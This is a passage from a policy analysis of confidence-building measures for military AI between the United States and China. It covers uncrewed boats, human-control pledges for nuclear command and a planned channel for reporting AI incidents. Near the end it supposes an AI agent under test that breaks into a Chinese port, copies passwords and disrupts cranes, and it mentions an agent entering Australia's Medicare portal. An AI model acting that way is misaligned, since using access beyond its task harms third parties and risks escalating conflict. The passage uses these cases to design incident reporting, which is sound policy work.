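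More recent work mostly repeats the case for an agreement. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, presents such measures as a way forward while global negotiations are deadlocked. *Trust by Design* (2025), a brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for the United States and China to adopt joint verification and procedures for notifying each other of incidents. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, now describes the agreement as a forum for sharing information about machine-learning systems and suggests that it could build on the existing US-Chinese maritime talks.

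Five years after the first proposal, the agreement is still only an idea, and few people have worked on the details. The philanthropic group Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether it was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at the resulting workshop guessed that the attendees had spent more hours on the subject that day than anyone had in all previous years.

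### A boat that loses its link

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat in the South China Sea loses its satellite link five nautical miles from a Chinese destroyer. The boat keeps heading towards the destroyer at 25 knots, and the destroyer is approaching at 15. At a combined 40 knots, they will meet in seven and a half minutes, and the destroyer's captain will have 90 seconds left when they are one nautical mile apart.

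The international collision rules apply to an autonomous boat as they do to any other vessel. Its software could follow some of them, such as the rule that when two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its right must give way. Other rules assume a human crew. Every vessel must keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and a captain who doubts another ship's intentions sounds five short blasts on the horn. An autonomous boat would need microphones to detect the blasts and software to interpret them.

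The rules also have a signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre, which is two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. It is the closest they come to a warning that control has been lost, but it does not quite fit, because a boat that has lost its link may still steer perfectly well even though it no longer receives orders.

Under CUES, the captain would probably call the boat by radio and ask what it was doing. Nobody is on board to answer, and if the boat relays radio calls to its operators through the satellite link, they will not hear the question.

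The boat may not even count as a warship, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines as a ship commanded by a commissioned officer, with a crew under military discipline. The 1972 agreement used much the same definition for warships and covered only manned aircraft. A government that copied its text would therefore leave out many of the craft it wanted to cover. CUES already mentions uncrewed aircraft, but Shugart concludes that uncrewed surface ships need new or amended agreements.

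A signal light on an unmanned boat could help a destroyer's captain, but it would also give away information about the boat. If the light meant "nobody on board", the captain would know not to expect a reply, and that sinking the boat would kill no one. If it meant "running on its own", he would also know that jamming its link might not stop it. "Link lost" would be the most useful signal and the most revealing. If the destroyer had been jamming the boat, the captain would learn that the jamming had worked and that the operators could not order the boat to escape.

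Horowitz and Scharre also point out that many systems switch between modes, and that even their own operators have sometimes misunderstood what the systems would do. A foreign captain would find their behavior even harder to predict, and trusting a signal he had misread could be more dangerous than having no signal.

A rule about behaviour would reveal less. For example, the two navies could agree that any uncrewed boat that loses its link must turn away from crewed ships and stop, and must never come within one mile of them. Captains in 1972 could work with the phrase "well clear", but a programmer needs a specific distance. The operators could then radio the destroyer from a nearby ship and say what the boat was about to do. If the boat came within a mile anyway, the destroyer's captain would have 90 seconds and a clear reason to treat it as a danger. He might well destroy it, but he would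 be much less likely to think a war had started.

One drawback of a fixed line is that it makes violations obvious, and Shugart warns that in a crisis a government could use a violation to justify escalation.

### The drone that China took in 2016

On 15 December 2016, the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, was about to recover two underwater gliders roughly 50 nautical miles off the Philippines when a Chinese navy ship that had been following it lowered a small boat and took one of them. The Pentagon said the glider had been measuring things like temperature and salinity and carried an English label identifying it as US property. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. China returned the glider on 20 December.

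The link had not failed in this case, and there was little room for confusion. The drone was labelled, its mother ship was in sight, and the Americans were asking for it back over the radio. Marking a drone identifies its owner, which can help a rival navy avoid an accident but does not stop it from taking the drone deliberately. CUES and the rules of behaviour were both two years old, and neither covered picking up another navy's equipment.

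However, the dispute was over in five days. Unlike after the EP-3 landed on Hainan, China was holding no crew, so the two governments only had to arrange a handover.

### Secrecy, software updates and interference

Navies have good reasons to hide what their autonomous craft can do, and any notice or signal gives a rival something to exploit. The 1972 agreement dealt with this by leaving out what the Americans most wanted to hide. A new agreement could similarly cover only surface craft and aircraft in peacetime. That would be easier to accept, but it would leave underwater drones, which are the hardest for a rival to see and identify, without rules.

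Rules also tend to fail when obeying them creates too great a military disadvantage. Under prize law, a submarine was supposed to surface before attacking a merchant ship. Surfacing exposed submarines to attack in the First World War, so commanders stopped doing it. Similarly, an autonomous boat that stops whenever it loses its communications link would be useless in a war in which both sides jam communications, and each navy would disable that function. This is a reason to limit the rule to peacetime, when an accident could start a war.

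Another objection is that nobody can see autonomy from outside. Shugart accepts this and would write rules only about what a rival can observe: a drone's position, speed, markings, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed. The rules would not cover whether software or a distant operator is steering, or what the drone will do if threatened, because a rival cannot tell.

This still leaves the question of intent, because a faulty boat and a provocative one can make exactly the same turn. A yearly review could help here. Suppose that a navy's boats really do malfunction in 1% of encounters, and that each encounter is independent. In 20 encounters near a disputed reef, the chance of three or more malfunctions is:

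1 − (0.99^20 + 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 + 190 × 0.01^2 × 0.99^18) ≈ 0.1%

The rival can learn very little from one strange turn by a boat, but the owner would struggle to explain three as bad luck. The owner could reply, perhaps correctly, that the faults share a cause, such as local interference with satellite navigation. It would then have to show that the same boats fail in similar conditions elsewhere. Officers who already discuss "typical cases" could have this argument with few new procedures.

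Software creates a problem that navies did not have in 1972. A navy may describe how its boats behave in May, then install an update in June that makes the description false. Puscas reports a similar weakness in the yearly forms that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention. Few states submit them consistently, scientific advances can make the questions outdated, and honest mistakes in the answers can damage trust. A promise about behaviour lasts longer than a description of software. A navy that promises to stay a mile away must test every update against that promise, and its rival does not need to know which version is running. But the rival cannot check that the navy did the tests, so it will discover a bad update only when a boat comes too close.

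The hardest objection to answer is that uncrewed craft invite interference. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented this. He adds that a navy may harass a drone to learn about its programming or its operators' training from how it reacts.

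Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a government could announce that its drones will shoot back if anyone fires at them. If every country did this and no drone fired first, nobody would have a reason to start shooting. But the policy requires drones to recognise attacks correctly. Patriot's software mistook a descending British jet for a missile, and a drone could mistake a flare or a collision for an attack and kill people on a crewed ship. The threat also would not have protected the glider, since nobody shot at it.

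A government could also decide to tolerate some interference. Shugart points out that in a serious crisis, attacking a drone may let leaders show resolve without killing anyone. They might then deliberately ignore the rules, which could be safer than firing at a crewed ship.

Beijing would probably object to verification more than to the rules. According to Shugart, Chinese experts tend to think that inspections favour the stronger side and that trust has to come before verification. Americans usually expect verification to create trust. A rule that an uncrewed boat must stop when it loses its communications link needs no inspectors, because the crew of a nearby destroyer can see whether the boat has stopped.

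## The pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control

Since 2022 the United States, Britain, France and China have all promised that people will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Foreign governments cannot watch that decision being made, so they have to rely heavily on these promises. The wording of each promise determines how much of the nuclear command system it covers.

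### From three allies to Lima

In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This wording covers the information a leader acts on as well as the launch itself. The paper did not list the actions that counted as critical.

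In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to join the United States in pledging to keep nuclear weapons under human control. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing's account of the meeting included the same statement. Even this brief statement was progress, because the Chinese military had earlier refused to put AI on the agenda of its talks with the Pentagon.

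The Lima sentence is narrower than the allied promise of 2022 because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes Lima more broadly, as a consensus that nuclear weapons are always under human control, and calls it "a clear red line". That line rules out letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, but it does not cover a machine that gives a president a false warning of incoming missiles.

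In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control and oversight. Well over 100 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. The resolution is not binding, and a vote against it does not show that a government wants AI to launch its missiles, since the United States had already promised not to allow that. But the vote suggests that a government may accept the principle in its own words and still not want a majority of non-nuclear states to write the rules for its command system.

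### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The evidence for a newer and wider understanding comes mainly from a television interview. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

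Bessent's versions are different rules. Taken literally, the first covers every military decision, including whether a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile. The last probably would not cover the battery, because one interception is not a major operation. A general could also obey the last version by ordering an offensive and letting software choose every target. Being "involved" in a decision is also weaker than controlling it.

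No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent was in a good position to know what the presidents said. He is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint, and he sat beside Trump as the meeting opened, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump's own remarks add little because, as reported, he did not mention military action in any of them. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, and he told Fox News that both of them wanted regulations. At the same summit, he also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

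The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's either. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The state news agency presents this as Xi's view and does not say that Trump agreed, nor does it mention military decisions. Xi had already used the phrase at the White House in September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

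Bessent may still be right, because leaders can agree on things that neither side writes down. But the two governments did not publish the same promise after Shenzhen, as they had after Lima. If the Chinese military automated something that Bessent believes the agreement forbids, Washington would have no text to cite, and Beijing would have the same problem with the Pentagon. The reported wording from Shenzhen also does not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would count as a major military action.

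### The three-power declaration

Later that day, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a written declaration. It is separate from the understanding that Bessent described and does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, three of which concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the limits of international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

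They gave no timetable for that dialogue. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but said that "we need much more than rhetoric". The sentence goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Russia had last repeated it with the other recognised nuclear powers in January 2022, seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

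A dialogue about risks may suit Beijing better than one about warhead numbers. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Beijing refuses to accept limits until the other two make deep cuts. Talks about how each country checks missile warnings would not require China to limit its warheads.

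Xi also proposed that the three countries set up mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention to keep frictions from escalating. *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges*, an article by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the proposal but includes no Russian reply. The declaration left the proposal out. The only follow-up announced at the summit was a promise by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, that the three would keep coordinating at working level, but he named no forum or date.

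A three-way mechanism could begin by filling the gap in ballistic missile launch notifications. Washington and Moscow have exchanged these under a 1988 agreement, and Moscow and Beijing have had a similar agreement since 2009. Washington and Beijing had none in September 2024, when China fired a test missile into the Pacific, although Beijing did warn Washington beforehand. Advance notice gives officers an innocent explanation when sensors detect a launch. But Beijing has often not answered crisis calls, and it might be no more willing to answer one with Moscow also on the line.

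### Six steps from sensor to launch

Any of these promises could mean several things in practice, because nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is a chain of people and machines. AI could enter it at any of six steps:

| Step | What AI might do | What human control could require |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out possible missiles in satellite and radar data | Staff can see the raw data, including what the software discarded |
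| Warning | Classify a signal as an attack and raise the alarm | An officer confirms the alarm before passing it on |
| Assessment | Estimate how many missiles there are, who sent them and where they will land | Analysts make their own estimate from separate data |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses | Advisers can add options and reject the ranking |
| Decision | Choose a response | The leader chooses, and can choose to wait |
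| Launch | Transmit the order and fire the weapons | Crews authenticate the order and act by hand |

The Lima promise covers only the fifth step. The allied promise of 2022 could cover all six, depending on which actions its signatories consider critical.

Human control also varies in strength. As with Patriot's two modes, a system might wait for approval or proceed unless somebody objects. Proceeding by default would be very dangerous at the launch step, because the missiles would launch even if the person on duty had died or lost the connection.

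Human control early in the chain has prevented at least one mistake from going further. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov worked at the warning step, far below the leader who would have made the decision, so a government could replace his post with software without breaking the promise made in Lima.

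AI might even make warnings more accurate, because good software could learn to recognise sunlight on clouds. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is unrealistic and wants both countries to consider AI's benefits too. Keeping a person at every step doesn't guarantee that false alarms will be caught. Petrov was sceptical of a system he knew well, but the Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs.

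### A false warning with a human in charge

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Nuclear warning is a good subject for such a scenario because a leader may have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond.

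Suppose that a president's command system uses four programs, and the first mistakes sunlight on clouds in satellite data for 12 incoming missiles. The second checks the alarm and confirms it. The third summarises intelligence on the enemy and classifies its recent movements as consistent with an attack. The fourth ranks the possible responses and puts an immediate launch at the top, before the reported missiles can destroy the president's own. The president reads the briefing, thinks about it and decides whether to launch, so the outcome depends on a human decision, as the Lima pledge requires.

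Some invented numbers show how little the president may have to go on. Say that the chance of an attack being under way at any given check is 1 in 10,000, and that the first program detects 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks without one. After one alarm, the probability of a real attack is:

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

So even this fairly accurate program is probably wrong when it raises an alarm. If the second program agrees, has the same error rates, and makes mistakes that are independent of the first program's, the probability of an attack rises to 99%. But if both programs learned from the same old data and read the same satellites, so that the second repeats 90% of the first one's false alarms, the probability rises only to about 10%.

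In both cases, the president is told that two systems agree. The actual danger is 99% in one case and 10% in the other, but the president cannot tell from the briefing which case applies. The matching reports before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 may have had the same weakness.

The third program can add to the danger by exaggerating the threat in its intelligence summary. If the summary convinces the president that the chance of an attack was already 1 in 100 before the alarm, a single alarm raises the president's estimate to 91%. The president could therefore believe a false alarm even if the warning program works exactly as its makers intended. The fourth program may add no error of its own and still do harm by ranking responses to an attack that isn't happening.

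What would help most here is a separate source of evidence, such as a radar crew who have not seen the alarm, and the freedom to wait. Qi Haotian, whose essay appears in the same collection as Sun's, calls for a mutual promise of no first use of nuclear weapons. That would not solve this problem, because a president who believes the warning thinks the enemy has already struck first. A promise not to launch on warning alone would address it more directly, but would be harder to obtain from a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground. According to American reports on the Chinese military, China was long content to retaliate after an attack but has been building the ability to launch on warning.

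### Why the pledge may be worth little

The promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear use looks much like what economists call cheap talk, a statement that a liar can make as easily as an honest speaker. Few leaders would want to let a machine make that decision, so a government can make the promise without changing anything it does. A government that secretly automated the decision would also have every reason to keep making the promise.

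A breach of the pledge would be hard to detect. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. An inspector in a command post could watch an officer at a screen, but could not tell whether the officer would question the information on it or just press the button. The government could also install different software the day after the visit. It would be very unlikely to allow the visit at all, because understanding a rival's command system makes it easier to attack. Sun concedes that transparency about nuclear forces will be hard to achieve in the near term and that verification remains a problem.

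States can't detect a breach of the pledge by watching how a weapon behaves, although a destroyer's crew would judge an uncrewed boat that way. An automated launch system might sit unused for decades, and its first visible action would be a nuclear strike.

Governments that make this pledge give up a form of automation that some people want. Two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States needed an AI-based system to respond to a nuclear attack, because faster missiles were leaving the president too little time. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a motive to build such a system. If an anxious general requested one, officials who opposed it could point to the pledge. In the United States, they could also point to the defence law for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress stated that AI should not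 compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order.

Defenders of the pledge make a more modest case for it. Sun calls the Lima consensus a solid foundation for the next stage of cooperation. An American negotiator can now ask a Chinese counterpart which officer confirms a missile warning, without first arguing that their governments should discuss AI and nuclear weapons. One place to ask could be the AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

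A starting point is only useful if somebody builds on it, though, and the public record since Lima is not encouraging. The accounts from Shenzhen two years later are broader than the Lima sentence but vaguer, and none of them defines human control or specifies the steps at which it applies. It is some comfort that Biden's successor has at least accepted something like the Lima principle, but the hard questions are about procedure.

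### Sun Chenghao's two extensions, and Russia

Sun proposes widening the Lima promise and making it more detailed. China and the United States would urge Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear-armed states to make the same promise, and would promote it together at the UN. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons, though Sun would initially leave it to unofficial experts to define these. Sun sees an opportunity in Trump's wish to be known as a peace president.

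Britain and France pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control two years before China did, and in wider terms, so they seem out of place on a list of countries to bring into the pledge. It would be more useful for China to match their wording by extending its own pledge to the information on which a decision rests. Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not made the pledge. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and the United States and China would eventually have to approach them as well.

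Sun's second proposal is the better one. Experts would divide nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into steps of deployment and decision-making, identify the risks at each step, and look for red lines that both sides could accept. In the false-warning example, a useful red line at the second step would require a person to check any alarm, before it reached a leader, against a sensor that the alarm software did not use. Each government could say that it follows this rule without revealing how its software works.

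A rival still could not verify the claim, but a specific rule is somewhat harder to fake than a general principle, since many officers would know whether the procedure existed and some might eventually talk. However, a list of forbidden uses may seem to permit everything left off it. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Sun's caution about rushing into military talks, because scholars can draw up a list of steps but only the two militaries know where they have put AI.

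Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but does not specify how much of the president's information may come from AI. In Shenzhen, Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The offer was general and did not mention nuclear command.

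Moscow also has a particular reason to be vague. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, it monitored for nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the high command, and a few officers in a deep bunker then had to decide whether to launch. Russian commanders have said the system still exists. A rival who is unsure how it works has to assume that killing Russia's leaders would not prevent retaliation.

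If those officers are still in the bunker, Russia could probably accept the Lima wording without changing Perimeter, because a human would make the decision. But he would be a duty officer cut off from his government, and he would get almost all his information about the war from the machine.

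## The US-China talks on AI and the planned incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Their officials had first discussed AI risks in Geneva more than two years earlier, but the talks then stopped. By late November neither government had said publicly who would answer warnings sent through the channel or what would count as an incident.

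### Geneva and the gap that followed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the Geneva talks when they met in California in late 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line for AI, and a large American delegation arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese officials quickly turned the discussion to American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

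Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". He also thinks they cared less than Americans did about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, so warnings about losing control of one seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is so uninterested and thinks it did not choose to trail the United States in AI.

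Sullivan's two explanations have different implications for later talks. Officials who doubted the danger was real might change their minds after a frightening demonstration, while officials who suspected a trap might see the demonstration as part of it. However, every witness the newspaper names is American. A Chinese participant might instead say that the American delegation wanted to discuss AI but not the chips it runs on.

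Biden and Xi still agreed in Lima that November to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, restricted access to a new model called Mythos because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This fits Sullivan's idea that Chinese officials had found the risks abstract. But Mythos is above all a powerful hacking tool, so the alarm may have reflected fear of a rival's new weapon rather than fear of losing control of one's own.

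In Beijing the two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would start talks, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The first meeting on AI took about four months to happen.

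Relations over AI got worse in the meantime. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes a growing debate in Washington over whether Chinese companies had copied the abilities of American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing its own agenda, which left the United States to shape most of the proposals.

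### The September agreement

The meeting took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) names Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the leaders. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The next day, Bessent said on television that the two sides had already agreed on an "incident line" (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

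China's Commerce Ministry was more reserved. On 24 September it said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism.

After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published the agreement in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI". These differences are small, and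 each government can now hold the other to its published commitments.

The agreement is closer to what Washington wanted than to what Beijing usually asks for. On 28 September a foreign reporter raised this with Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, and said that China had long supported broad international rules for AI, while this was a narrow arrangement for warnings. Guo replied that China was willing to keep talking through the dialogue but still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

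Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, seven weeks after the agreement, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026).

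### The missing November round

The public record to late November does not confirm that the next round took place. The governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th, but no known official statement supports that date. It also reported that the two sides had agreed to meet in the fourth quarter, although both published texts mention November.

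Trump and Xi may have held the promised exchange themselves when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks there. But the main reported result on AI, the unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions, would not set up an incident channel.

China's Commerce Ministry reports on other parts of the trade mechanism fairly promptly. The farm trade group met on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry published an account the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The ministry's silence about AI is only weak evidence that nothing happened, since officials might prefer to keep talks on AI risks confidential. Neither government had announced a threshold, staff or a procedure for the channel.

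Expectations for the round had been low. Several American experts told VOA that a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to show both governments were serious. If that exchange happened in private, it may have been useful, but companies and duty officers still have no public procedure for sending an alert.

### Four designs for a channel

Researchers have been more specific than the governments. Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, co-wrote two of the proposals. The proposal with Koh describes a narrow, voluntary channel for urgent notices. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* describes a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information and review past incidents. Godek and Elmgren adapt the format from the two countries' maritime safety talks.

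Ruhl had proposed a broader hotline in June 2024, just after the Geneva talks. He drew on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. Xiao would start with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and gradually expand them into a fuller crisis mechanism.

| Proposal | Trigger | Home and staff | Message | Follow-up |
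|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | A sudden malfunction, misuse or theft that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Diplomats and AI regulators, with no military host | Technical facts, without attribution or intelligence | Regular exchanges outside emergencies |
| Godek and Elmgren | Incidents that fit definitions both sides have agreed | A coordinating group, with officials and industry experts in civilian and military subgroups | Notices under an agreed procedure, plus routine information | Joint consultation and review |
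| Ruhl | Civilian or military incidents, including some in other countries | A new hotline or the existing ones | Explanations of incidents, plus notice of major training runs and military deployments | Joint action to contain the danger |
| Xiao | Major failures, unexpected model behaviour, serious cyber events | Contact points in relevant agencies | Incident and vulnerability notices | Growth into a formal crisis mechanism |

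Qi Haotian proposes a short incident notice with two questions, whether an anomaly is real and whether it is spreading. These are sensible questions for the first hour because an engineer may be able to answer them long before anyone knows the cause. The notice could go through any of the four channels.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the American end of the nuclear risk centre, host the US side of the channel with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with AI developers. Their Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The choice of host involves a trade-off, because diplomats know how to send a careful message but could not explain a software fault, and the technical staff who could explain it could not commit their governments.

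Agreeing on what should trigger the channel is even harder. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent entering, without permission, websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

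These thresholds would give different results if an agent like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal got into a Chinese ministry's portal and did no serious harm. Washington would have to report it under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's. Elmgren and Koh's threshold also seems to exclude it, because they count only events that endanger life or property and demand an urgent, large-scale response. Beijing might therefore receive no warning about the kind of intrusion it could mistake for espionage.

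A lower threshold would produce more messages about trivial events, and officials might stop reading them carefully. The trigger could instead depend on how an event might look to the other side, as well as on the damage. A harmless intrusion into a military supplier would then deserve an urgent call, while a costly failure inside an American bank might not. Minor cases could go into the routine exchanges that Elmgren and Koh want anyway, and those exchanges would also show whether the line works.

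### One alert, from the company to Beijing

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent when its monitoring software detects traffic to an unknown address. An engineer stops the agent and preserves its records. Three hours later, she learns that the address belongs to a container port in eastern China and the agent has copied passwords and disrupted the cranes there.

The company spends another hour deciding whom to tell, then calls CAISI. Officials there have to judge whether the incident meets the agreed threshold and ask whether any American agency is running its own operation inside the port. Without checking, they could falsely state that no Americans meant to be there. An intelligence agency might refuse to answer, so the safest message would describe only what the company's agent did.

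By the ninth hour the State Department is ready to send the message. It gives the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the accounts it entered and the moment the engineer stopped it. The department also admits in the message that the company does not yet know whether the agent left any programs behind.

A duty officer in Beijing acknowledges the message within minutes, then passes it to technical staff, who compare it with the port's records and check whether the strange activity stopped when the Americans say it did. They lock the accounts, look for leftover programs and send back questions. The officer also has to reach whoever is considering a response. If the security services received the port's alarm nine hours earlier, they may already have told China's leaders that this was an American attack.

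In this example, the line between the capitals adds a few minutes of delay, and the company and its government add almost all the rest. A faster line would save little time, but the governments could save more by deciding in advance which office a company calls and who may approve a message.

### What a message is worth

Chinese analysts would still have to decide whether to believe it. Say that before any message arrives, they put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. They expect Washington to send the words "it was an accident" in 95% of real accidents, but also in 60% of attacks, since an attacker has good reason to lie. After the message, the chance of an attack is:

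(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

The statement has made an attack only somewhat less likely, because a liar could send it almost as easily.

Now suppose that the message includes details the port can check, such as the agent's addresses and the accounts it holds. An attacker would often lose access by disclosing them, so such details might accompany only 10% of attacks. If they still accompany 95% of accidents, the chance falls much further:

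(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

These numbers are all invented, and the result depends heavily on how suspicious the analysts are at the start. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they might begin by putting the chance of an attack at 70%. The same checkable message would then lower it only to 20%, which could still frighten a government into retaliating.

The calculation also assumes that American companies notice nearly all of their accidents in time. If they notice only half, Washington can send its bare statement in only 47.5% of accidents, while an attacker, who knows what it has done, still sends it in 60% of attacks. Receiving the statement then raises the chance that the incident was an attack from 20% to 24%, because a prompt explanation is more likely after an attack than after an accident.

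Silence can also mislead. If both sides expect a statement after 95% of accidents and none arrives, the chance that the incident was an attack rises from 20% to 67%. A government that promises prompt warnings and then fails to detect an accident may therefore look guiltier than one that promised nothing.

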